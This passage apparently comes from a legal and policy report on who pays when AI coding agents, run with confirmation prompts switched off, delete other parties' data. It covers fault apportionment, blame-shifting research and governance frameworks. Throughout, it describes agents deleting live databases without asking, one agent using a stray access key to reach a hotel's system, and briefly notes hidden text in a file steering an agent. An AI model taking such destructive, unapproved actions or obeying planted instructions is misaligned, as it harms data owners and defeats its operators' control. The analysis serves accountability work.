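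Under that approach, the remaining shares add up to 45%. The clinic's 10% is two-ninths of that, so it bears about $22,200 of the total loss and recovers about $77,800. The harness developer pays about $44,400, the platform $22,200 and the model provider $11,100.

| Rule, if the user pays nothing | User 55%, harness developer 20% | User 45%, harness developer 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $35,000 | $45,000 |
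| Proportional reallocation | About $77,800 | About $81,800 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

In the second column, ten points of fault shift from the user to the harness developer. Under several liability, the clinic then recovers $10,000 more, because a company that can pay is now liable for that share. A clinic in that position would therefore prefer to blame the harness developer, even if it thinks the user behaved worse.

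Fourteen states, including Florida and Georgia, generally use several liability, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026). Seven keep joint and several liability in full. These include the four states that keep contributory negligence, and Washington, D.C. also combines the two rules. Where both rules apply, a blameless clinic could collect all $100,000 from the model provider, while a clinic that was 10% at fault would get nothing. The $90,000 result is possible in the other three states, Delaware, Massachusetts and Rhode Island.

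The remaining 29 states mix the two systems. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, so the clinic could collect $90,000 there, but each defendant would owe only its own share of a patient's damages for pain and suffering. Other states make a defendant pay the other defendants' shares only if its own share of fault is large enough. In Iowa the threshold is 50%, which wouldn't help the clinic because the only defendant above it has no money.

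The threshold in Illinois is 25%. With the harness developer at 20%, the clinic collects $35,000. With the developer at 30%, it can collect the full $90,000 from the developer alone. (Below the threshold, an Illinois defendant is still jointly liable for medical expenses, which would help the patient but not the clinic.)

Reallocating an insolvent defendant's share of the damages has support in case law and model statutes. The mock-jury study by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cites *Ambriz v. Kress*, a 1983 California case. The court approved dividing an insolvent defendant's share between a driver who was 20% at fault for her own accident and a defendant who was 10% at fault. The driver had to absorb two-thirds of that share.

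The clinic can also lose money by suing too few companies. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* explains that states differ on whether a jury may assign fault to someone who isn't in the case. Florida allows it if the defendant names the absent party and proves its fault. If the clinic sued only the harness developer in Florida, the developer could blame the user, the platform and the model provider, and the clinic might collect just $20,000.

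### Who should bear the missing share

These figures illustrate the main objection to joint and several liability. A model provider that was 5% at fault could have to pay $90,000, eighteen times its share, because its customer's customer went bankrupt. The provider would probably also be the richest defendant, so claimants would have a reason to look for some small fault in how it trained the model.

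The argument for joint and several liability is that each company's carelessness was a cause of the whole loss, even if the company was assigned only a percentage of the fault. Several liability also leaves the injured person, who may have done nothing wrong, to bear a bankrupt party's share.

Several liability is defensible for the clinic, which chose its software supplier and could have asked whether the supplier was insured. It is much harder to justify for the patient, who had no such choice and would go without compensation if the supplier ran out of money.

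Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone whose careless deployment or use of generative AI combines to cause a single injury. They point out that Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability but make exceptions for toxic spills. One of their concerns is that people who blame the AI itself may shift that blame to its user, who is often less able to pay than the company that deployed it. They concede that the rule could be expensive for small AI companies. It could be just as hard on a user with modest savings, who would have to cover an insolvent harness developer's share as well as their own.

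### Claims between the defendants

A defendant who has paid more than its share can usually seek the excess from the others through a claim called contribution. Suppose the model provider has paid the clinic $90,000 but its own share was $5,000. It would seek $20,000 from the harness developer, $10,000 from the platform and $55,000 from the user. If the user has nothing, the provider recovers $30,000 and bears the remaining $60,000 itself.

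A court can spread that shortfall among the remaining companies. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), another California case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, two solvent defendants were 10% and 40% at fault. The court treated the insolvent one as if it had never been involved, so they bore 20% and 80% of the loss. Under the same approach, the harness developer would pay about $51,400 of the clinic's $90,000, the platform $25,700 and the model provider $12,900.

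These claims aren't available everywhere. Alabama generally doesn't let one wrongdoer recover from another without a valid indemnity agreement, so a model provider that paid a blameless clinic $100,000 there would probably have to bear all of it. States with several liability have less need for contribution, because nobody should have paid more than their share.

In California, a defendant that settles in good faith is protected from contribution claims, and its payment reduces what the other defendants owe. If the platform settled with the clinic for $5,000, the clinic could still collect $85,000 from the model provider, but the provider could not recover the remaining $5,000 of the platform's $10,000 share from the platform.

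In England, the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* lets the court order whatever contribution is just and equitable, but the court can't make a party contribute more than a liability cap it had agreed with the victim before the accident. Such caps matter most when the user is the victim, because the user has a contract with the harness developer but often has none with the model provider.

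If an English court let the user who was 45% at fault for a $100,000 loss collect the full $55,000 from the model provider, the provider would normally ask the harness developer for $35,000. But if the user had agreed to cap the developer's liability at $120, the provider could get only $120 from the developer. Even if the platform then paid its $15,000 share, the provider would bear $39,880 despite being only 5% at fault. If the user's contract validly excluded the developer's liability for lost data, the developer would owe no contribution. A model provider that sells to harness developers therefore has good reason to want its own protection written into their contracts with users.

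The same cap works differently when the clinic is the victim, since the clinic never agreed to it. If the model provider pays the clinic and seeks contribution from the harness developer, the developer can't reduce its share by relying on the cap in its contract with the user. If the user pays the clinic, the developer can rely on any express term in their contract that limits or excludes contribution between them. An ordinary liability cap does that only if it is worded broadly enough. An indemnity can override the percentage shares entirely.

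When a cap and a reduction for fault apply to the same claim, English courts reduce the damages first and then apply the cap, under the 1945 Act. With a $60,000 cap, the user who was 45% at fault could recover the full $55,000. If the court applied the cap first, the user would get only $33,000.

### The European rules

Under the new EU Product Liability Directive (Council of the European Union, 2024), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the damage was partly the fault of the injured person or someone they are responsible for. But a manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced because a third party also contributed to the damage.

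Suppose an agent in bypass mode deletes a patient's appointment and the delay causes €100,000 of harm. If the harness was defective, the patient can claim the whole amount from its developer, however careless the user was, because the user is a third party to that claim. But if a hobbyist turns off the prompts and a defective harness erases their family photographs, the hobbyist is the injured person. A court may then reduce the compensation because they turned off the prompts, and the directive sets no percentage at which the claim must fail.

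If more than one company is liable under the directive for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. Those companies could include the provider of a defective model, but not a company that only used the agent.

A company that pays the victim can seek reimbursement from the other liable companies under national law. To protect small software makers, the directive allows an exception. If a small firm supplies a software component to another manufacturer, the two can agree that the manufacturer won't seek reimbursement from the firm. The victim can still claim against the firm. If all the liable companies are insolvent, a country may pay the victim through a compensation scheme, but the directive doesn't require one.

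### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), approved on May 14, requires courts in the lawsuits it covers to allocate fault among the companies that develop an AI system and those that use it ("deployers") according to their relative fault. The law covers decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

The rule applies only to claims of unlawful discrimination under state law, and only when an automated system materially influenced an important decision about a person. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The rule could apply if an employer used an agent to rank job applicants and the agent unlawfully favoured younger ones. It wouldn't apply to the deletion of "bookings-2", which was not a decision about anyone. The Act also excludes routine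 scheduling and has no category for a platform that only carried out a command.

Even within that narrow area, the Act creates no new right to sue and no new joint and several liability, and it doesn't assign fault to the person who suffered discrimination unless existing law already did.

A developer is liable under the Act only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. If Colorado extended that test to coding agents, a user of bypass mode could argue that the developer built and documented it. The developer could answer that its documentation recommends the mode only in isolated environments, so using it on a live database was not a documented use.

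The Act also voids contract terms that make one company cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory conduct, with an exception for a developer whose customer used the system in an unintended way. Companies can still buy insurance against discrimination claims. The ban doesn't apply to accidents like the one in the clinic example, so it wouldn't stop a harness developer in Colorado from enforcing an indemnity against a user whose agent had deleted a database.

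## Moral crumple zones: whether blame falls on the nearest person

If an agent deletes the clinics' appointments, the jury that sets each party's percentage of fault will hear about one developer who turned off the prompts, and about engineers at several companies who made their decisions months earlier. The developer's choice is much easier to picture. Jurors who blame the developer for that reason alone will assign the developer too large a share of the fault, and therefore of the damages.

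Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the mistake of blaming a person for an automated system's failure when that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish deliberately reverses this in her term, since the person takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. Elish, an anthropologist, was writing about public opinion and not legal liability, but she argues that public opinion can reach the courts through news coverage and official accident reports.

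### Three Mile Island and Flight 447

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water in part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. A backup supply couldn't reach the reactor because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators thought there was too much water, so they turned off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

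The operators made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water and nothing to show that the backup valves were closed. The operators had to work out the water level from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish points out that "human error" in such reports generally means the operators' error, although humans also designed the control room.

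Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the Airbus switched to a mode in which its computers no longer stopped the pilots from stalling it. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled.

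The cockpit's design made this mistake harder to correct. Once the nose was too high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. One pilot could also push his control stick forward while the other pulled back, without either feeling it. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

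American news reports concentrated on the pilots, who, according to the French accident report, had lost "cognitive control". A CNN story mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish adds that the junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes and had little practice flying by hand. People are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, yet American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the computers do.

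A French appeal court has since blamed Airbus and Air France for the crash. A lower court had cleared both companies in April 2023, finding some "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of involuntary manslaughter. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, it held them "solely and entirely responsible" because they could have dealt sooner with the icing and inadequate pilot training.

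The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, an amount that DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) calls symbolic. Both companies are appealing. Airbus (2026) objects that the judgment contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case.

The convictions support Elish's view that the early coverage was too hard on the pilots. The court went further than she did, since she accepts that the pilots should have been able to recover from the stall. The convictions also show that a moral crumple zone may not be permanent. But they took almost 17 years, and few people who lose a database could wait that long.

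### The safety driver in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* explains that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency, relying on the driver to do so. Elish reports that the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were also disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Vasquez was looking down towards a phone until about one second before the crash, and began to steer 0.02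 seconds before it.

The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with "automation complacency" as contributing causes.

The legal consequences were more one-sided. Uber settled a civil claim within two weeks, avoiding a court ruling on liability, according to Fortune (2018). A county prosecutor later found "no basis for criminal liability" by Uber (KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

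Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) quotes the prosecutor, who said Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was only a matter of time. The authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she was reading work messages and the show was playing on another phone.

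The Tempe crash fits Elish's concept only partly. Vasquez could steer and brake, and she might have saved Herzberg's life if she had been watching the road. But Uber decided that the car wouldn't brake on its own, and that one person would watch alone for rare emergencies. Uber paid the settlement, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. Something similar could happen to an employee who turns off an agent's prompts. The employer would usually have to compensate the clinics, but the employee might still lose their job and be known as the person who deleted the database.

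### Scapegoats and responsibility gaps

A scapegoat is someone others blame to protect themselves. If a manager tells developers to use bypass mode and later tells customers that a junior developer used it without permission, the junior developer is a scapegoat.

Elish says a moral crumple zone is "more than" this, because the way people build and regulate a system can push blame onto its operator even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose an honest investigator searches the company's computers after the clinics' appointments disappear. The investigator will find the user's saved acceptance of the bypass warning, but no record there of the cloud host's decision to let one key delete everything. The investigator may conclude that the user made the only human decision.

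Operators sometimes avoid blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display wrongly showed that no dose had been delivered, so technicians repeated the treatment. News reports blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish gives several reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians could not have seen the fault themselves, and the machine had plainly failed to do what its makers intended.

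The PocketOS accident was closer to Elish's other cases in two of these respects. Crane made it public the next day, and Railway's service worked as its engineers had designed it to. But many headlines blamed a "rogue" AI rather than Crane, which is more like the coverage of the Therac-25.

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, was worried about the opposite problem, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. He argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what to expect. By switching the machine on, the operator accepts responsibility for what it does in normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. People who burn down their house while using a candle properly have themselves to blame,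 but if the candle explodes, they can blame its maker.

Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since the sale, and nobody in the building had set it to make him wait. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap. He notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance.

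Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones therefore call for different remedies. If there is a responsibility gap, it is unfair to blame anyone, and the victim needs some other source of compensation. If there is a moral crumple zone, other people had at least as much control as the operator, and the remedy is to hold them responsible too. A responsibility gap may also lead to a moral crumple zone, because people who can't accept that nobody is to blame may blame the operator.

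An agent in bypass mode has some of the features that concerned Matthias. It can act too fast for anyone to supervise, and nobody can read its reasons directly from its neural network. But the harm it causes usually depends on decisions that people controlled. No person chose "bookings-2", yet the user, the harness developer or the platform could have made the agent's wrong guess harmless. There would be a real responsibility gap only if the accident had happened even though all of them took reasonable care.

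Matthias's account of the manual is more useful here. A manual tells users what to expect, and responsibility is supposed to come with the control this gives them. A warning that an agent may take "unintended actions" doesn't tell them what to expect, so it passes them the responsibility without the control. By contrast, a user who follows Anthropic's advice to use a container without internet access knows roughly the worst that can happen, and a user who ignores it has given up that control voluntarily.

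### Whether a bypass user is in a moral crumple zone

People who run an agent without confirmation prompts have usually chosen to, and they save time by doing so. By contrast, the pilots of Flight 447 didn't ask the autopilot to disconnect, and the operators at Three Mile Island didn't choose their gauges. An agent's user has almost no control over a command when it runs, but had plenty of control beforehand over what any command could damage. Someone who knowingly gives an agent access to a live system and keeps no backup deserves a good part of the blame.

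One of three arguments on the other side is that the prompts came too often for the user to read. If they gave little protection, as Anthropic's August study suggests, the user didn't give up much by turning them off.

Elish describes a similar problem in cars. In 2015 Tesla proposed requiring drivers to "sign off" on each automated lane change by using the turn signal. She says the human in such a system is "at once superfluous and essential". A driver who trusts the car will approve without much thought, but has still accepted responsibility for the lane change. Permission prompts can work the same way. The clearest example of a moral crumple zone may therefore be a user who left the prompts on, approved hundreds of harmless commands and then approved a harmful one.

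Another argument is that the maker sold the product on its autonomy. Elish quotes Elon Musk, who said in 2015 that Tesla's steering software was "almost to the point" where drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but insisted that they keep them on. Agent makers similarly advertise long, unsupervised tasks, while Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for every action in every mode. This argument is stronger for auto mode, which Anthropic recommends for such tasks, than for bypass mode, which it warns against.

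The last argument is that somebody else may have chosen the setting. It could have been an employer, the author of an inherited script or, for auto mode, the harness developer.

These arguments depend on facts that the parties can usually establish from settings files, logs and documentation.

| Question | Points towards blaming the user | Points towards a moral crumple zone |
|---|---|---|
| Who turned off the prompts? | The user, for this task | An employer, an earlier author of the script or the maker |
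| What were the prompts like? | Few, and clear about what the command would destroy | Constant, or too obscure to understand |
| Was there a safer way to do the same job? | Yes, and the user knew about it | No, or the employer had ruled it out |
| Who decided what the agent could reach? | The user gave it a live key | It found a key whose powers the user didn't know about |
| What had the maker said about this use? | Warned against it | Advertised it |
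| Did a safeguard fail? | No, the user had turned it off | Yes, and the user was relying on it |

Blame should usually depend most on who turned off the prompts and who decided what the agent could reach, because both concern control. By those measures, Alexey Grigorev was right to accept most of the blame for his lost course records, since he let the agent run Terraform and gave it the file that listed his live system. Crane's position is less clear, because he says he didn't know what the key could do, and nobody has established who let the command through. The strongest case of a moral crumple zone is a junior employee whose company turned off the prompts for everyone.

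Elish also warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A user embarrassed about turning off the prompts might never ask whether some other safeguard should have worked.

### What mock jurors do when they can't blame the AI

In Elish's main cases, people treated the machine as faultless and blamed the operator, but many people do blame the machine when it is an AI agent. Because an AI system can't pay damages, a court has to assign the system's share of the blame elsewhere. In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested where that share goes.

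The researchers recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and taught them what counts as fault in a negligence case. Each participant judged two of four fictional accidents, which produced 398 records. Each accident involved a victim who lost $100,000, a person who used an AI system, and the company that developed and deployed it.

One of the four closely resembles the clinic case. Mr. V, who owns an online electronics store, shares a server with his neighbour Mr. U, who owns a restaurant. Mr. V manages the server but hasn't labelled the files, and has ignored two emails recommending a free backup. Mr. U gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that Mr. V's data is there too. The system finds the server is full, assumes any order more than a week old is irrelevant, and deletes the old orders, most of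 which belong to Mr. V, without asking.

The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned some of the rules that turn fault into compensation, and divided it once more while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

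In the first phase, 69 (36%) of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both accidents gave the AI system some of the blame at least once. It received blame in 37% of the records for the data-loss accident, but in 10% of those for an accident in which an AI's diet plan had done no harm. One participant gave it 65% of the blame for the lost data because it had acted "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35%, but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

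People who thought of everyday AI systems as having feelings or self-control were hardly more likely to blame the AI. People who blamed the AI may simply have been blaming whatever deleted the files.

### Where the blame went

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when blame moves from the AI system to the user or the victim instead of the company. They measure it in two ways, which they explain using three participants who started with identical answers about a leaked book manuscript.

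| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| P167, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| P099, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| P033, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The *absolute* measure is based on the assumption that the company should take over the AI's whole share of the blame. P167 gave all 15 points to the company, so no blame leaked. P099 gave the company only seven, and the other eight leaked to the user and the victim.

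The *proportional* measure allows everyone's share to grow at the same rate. Without the AI, the original shares add up to 85%, so the user's 35% becomes about 41% and the victim's 10% becomes about 12%. P099 gave those answers, so this measure shows no leakage. P033's answers show leakage by both measures, because the company's share fell while the user's and the victim's rose well above 41% and 12%.

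By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records in which the AI had been blamed (73%). It leaked to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, which excludes two records in which the AI had received all the blame, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%).

The difference can be expensive for the victim. A victim who lost $100,000 is entitled to $90,000 on P167's figures and $75,000 on P033's. If the user has no money and each defendant owes only its own share, the victim collects $55,000 on P167's figures and $30,000 on P033's.

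The 73% figure is persuasive only to someone who thinks the company should answer for everything its AI does. Nguyen and colleagues give reasons for that view, such as the comparison with an employer, but don't fully commit to it. A juror who answered like P099 hasn't obviously been unfair to anyone. The 27% is better evidence that people shift blame towards individuals, though some participants may have changed their minds on a second reading. The experiment had no comparison group that divided the blame twice with the AI as an option both times.

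The results support part of Elish's argument, since blame that the AI couldn't bear often went to a person instead of a company. But by the proportional measure, that blame went to the victim alone almost as often as to the user alone (10 records compared with 13). In the data-loss accident, participants gave the victim an average of 41% of the fault in the second phase, presumably because he had ignored the advice about backups. A company that loses its own database through bypass mode is both the user and the victim, so it could be blamed as both.

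### Telling jurors what their percentages will cost

The third phase tested whether jurors would adjust the fault percentages to get the result they wanted. Some participants learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is 50% at fault. The others learned only rules under which compensation changes gradually.

Few participants took advantage of the thresholds. Only 10 of the 258 records in the threshold groups crossed a threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect on its own, but together they increased the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 7.6).

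None of the participants who did cross mentioned the money. One lowered Mr. V's fault for the lost data from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to recover damages, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised a company's fault from 10% to 51% by assuming that it had promised to keep a user's data safe, which was not in the description. In a real trial, it would be very hard to tell answers like these from a sincere change of mind.

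Nguyen and colleagues use both findings to support their proposal of joint and several liability for careless deployers and users. This rule would protect victims when jurors shift blame from the AI to a user who can't pay. They also argue that jurors are unlikely to invent fault just to make a rich company pay, because participants rarely adjusted their answers to reach a threshold.

The proposal would help victims more than users, who could still face a claim for contribution that included blame unfairly leaked to them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it would not help when blame leaks only to the victim, because the victim's own share still reduces the award. The reassurance about jurors is also tentative, since the results for joint and several liability by itself are consistent with anything from a 6.4-point fall to a 7.5-point rise in findings that favour the victim.

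### How far the results apply to bypass mode

The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 earlier studies on Prolific. Another 94 people quit before finishing, and because the screening questions were difficult, some of those people probably differed from the ones who stayed. Each participant decided alone after reading a paragraph, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and have to persuade one another. The experiment also combined the harness developer and the model provider into one company and left out the platform, so it can't show how jurors would divide blame among the businesses behind an agent.

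None of the four users had turned off any prompts. In the data-loss accident, the AI system didn't ask for consent before deleting files, and participants read that the company "could have easily built" a feature to do so. In the cases this report covers, the company built that feature and the user switched it off.

Jurors would probably blame such a user more than they blamed Mr. U. The experiment also tested a theory that people assign more blame to someone who both should and could have prevented an accident. When the theory predicted more blame for one party than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% expected by chance. Mr. U could have prevented the loss but had not promised to protect the data. A user who had accepted a warning about bypass mode would meet both conditions.

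Earlier experiments conflict on whether people blame humans or machines more. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed an automated system less than a human when the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes. Elish would predict this, and the case resembles an accident in which a model guesses wrong and a careless user lets the command run. But Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found in 2021 that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. Who gets more blame seems to depend heavily on what the human and the machine are each said to have done wrong.

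The real jurors in the Florida trial over Tesla's Autopilot treated the driver as the main culprit without letting the manufacturer off.

People may also separate blame from payment. Gabriel Lima and colleagues found in 2023 that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. A juror who shares this view might think the person who turned off the prompts behaved worst, yet want the developer to cover most of the loss. The juror couldn't directly express both opinions on a verdict form that only has space for percentages of fault.

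## Proposals for settling responsibility in advance

Existing law mostly assigns liability after an accident. Governments, standards bodies and insurers have proposed settling more of it in advance, and one difficult case shows how much each proposal would change. Suppose a developer at the appointment-software company runs an agent in bypass mode. The agent finds an old access key that a former colleague left on the laptop, uses it to get into a small hotel's reservations database, and deletes the database. The hotel loses $100,000 and has no contract with the software company, the harness developer or the model provider.

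Today the hotel would have to prove that one of the parties involved was careless or that the harness was defective, and then persuade a court to award compensation for lost data. A proposal helps the hotel only if it removes one of those obstacles or provides a defendant who can pay.

### Duties for each role

On January 22, 2026, Singapore launched a guide for organisations that deploy AI agents. In MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government called it the first of its kind. The current version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)'s *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), starts from the principle that these organisations, and the people who oversee the agents, remain accountable for what the agents do.

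IMDA recommends human approval before any irreversible action, such as permanently deleting data. It prefers to enforce approval through the system itself, because a model may "forget" a written instruction. If the person who should approve an action is unreachable, the system should refuse it. Bypass mode lets an agent take irreversible actions without approval, even when no one is reachable, and leaves any requirement to ask first to written instructions.

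One of IMDA's case studies resembles the PocketOS incident. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets a developer permanently approve a type of command, such as using `curl` to fetch documentation. If a later `curl` command looks riskier, the harness requires approval again. The agent at PocketOS used `curl` to send its deletion request, so a check like this might have caught it even if someone had put `curl` on an allowlist.

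IMDA also expects reviewers to grow careless and suggests tracking how often they refuse an action and how quickly they answer. By the first measure, the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone has stopped reading them.

The framework wouldn't provide the hotel with any compensation. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. The hotel could still cite the framework as evidence of what a careful company does, most obviously against the software company. This gives companies that deploy agents a reason to restrict them.

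The main objection is that these companies often can't see inside a vendor's product, and a small one can't negotiate terms with Anthropic. IMDA says a company that can't get the security features it needs should give the agent less to do or find another product. That is good advice before an accident, but the hotel would still be the only defendant after one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme on technical standards for agents in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). In October, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI. The practices are mainly for organisations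 that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say that companies deploying such agents may use them too.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set. Using a stranger's key would probably qualify, because an operator who asks an agent to tidy a cloud account doesn't mean a hotel's account as well. Bypass mode makes the definition harder to apply, since this operator had removed most of the explicit limits. If hidden text in a file had told the agent to use the key, the agencies would treat the deletion as instructed, so it would not primarily be a control incident.

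Several of the ten practices would help the hotel find out what happened, including keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties and giving outsiders a way to report harm. None of them covers compensation. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the agencies for leaving victims exposed. That criticism is fair about compensation, though NIST has no power to make anyone pay damages. The hotel could still cite the practices in court, as it could Singapore's framework.

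### The EU's oversight rules

The EU AI Act contains binding duties for companies that use AI, but few of them reach coding agents. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, mainly those used for listed purposes such as hiring, lending, education and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Users have five main duties under Article 26, as Reed and colleagues summarise it:

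- follow the developer's instructions
- have competent people oversee the system
- check the quality of the data they put into it
- monitor it and keep logs
- suspend it if risks emerge.

A company that ran a high-risk agent in bypass mode on a live system would probably break the Act's duty to follow instructions, because Anthropic recommends the mode only in isolated environments. The rules would cover an agent that ranked job applicants, but tidying a cloud account isn't a listed high-risk purpose, and Reed and colleagues point out that the Act largely doesn't apply to systems outside its categories.

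The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed purposes, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and require the model provider to document its testing and inform the companies that build on its model. Reed and colleagues note that this information is generic, so it wouldn't describe the dangers of a particular harness with its confirmation prompts off.

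Even if the high-risk rules covered the deletion, any fine would go to the state, though the hotel might be able to claim damages under national law. In Germany, a person who breaks a law meant to protect others can owe damages even for purely financial loss, but it is unsettled which duties in the AI Act count as protecting others.

Most of the Article 26 duties require a company to take care, for example by having oversight in place, but not to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. European data protection law is stricter, at least on paper. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible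 for what the system does.

Under a similar rule for agents, the permission setting would hardly matter, because the company would be responsible for the deletion whether or not a person had approved it. Critics could object that this punishes careful companies for errors they couldn't foresee. But Reed and colleagues say that regulators are usually more lenient with companies that followed official guidance, so the standard in practice falls somewhere between reasonable care and an absolute guarantee.

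### Liability bills in Washington and Brussels

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. A person harmed by one could sue its developer for a defective design, an inadequate warning or a broken promise about the product. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

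The bill would remove two of the hotel's obstacles. Nobody could argue that software isn't a product, and the hotel wouldn't have to prove that its data was property, because the bill's definition of harm includes financial injury. The harness developer would be the main defendant. The software company would be liable as a developer only if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it.

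Both sides would argue over what counts as "intentionally misused", much as they would over misuse under existing product law. The software company would add that its employee only wanted to save time. If the company won, the developer would bear most of the loss and so would have a strong reason to make bypass mode unavailable outside a container.

Opponents of such bills say the bills would slow new products and hurt small developers, who can't afford to defend lawsuits across the country. Supporters can answer that a design defect claim still depends on whether a reasonable alternative existed, as it does for cars and power tools. Under that test, a developer with good safeguards would win the case but would still have to pay for its defense.

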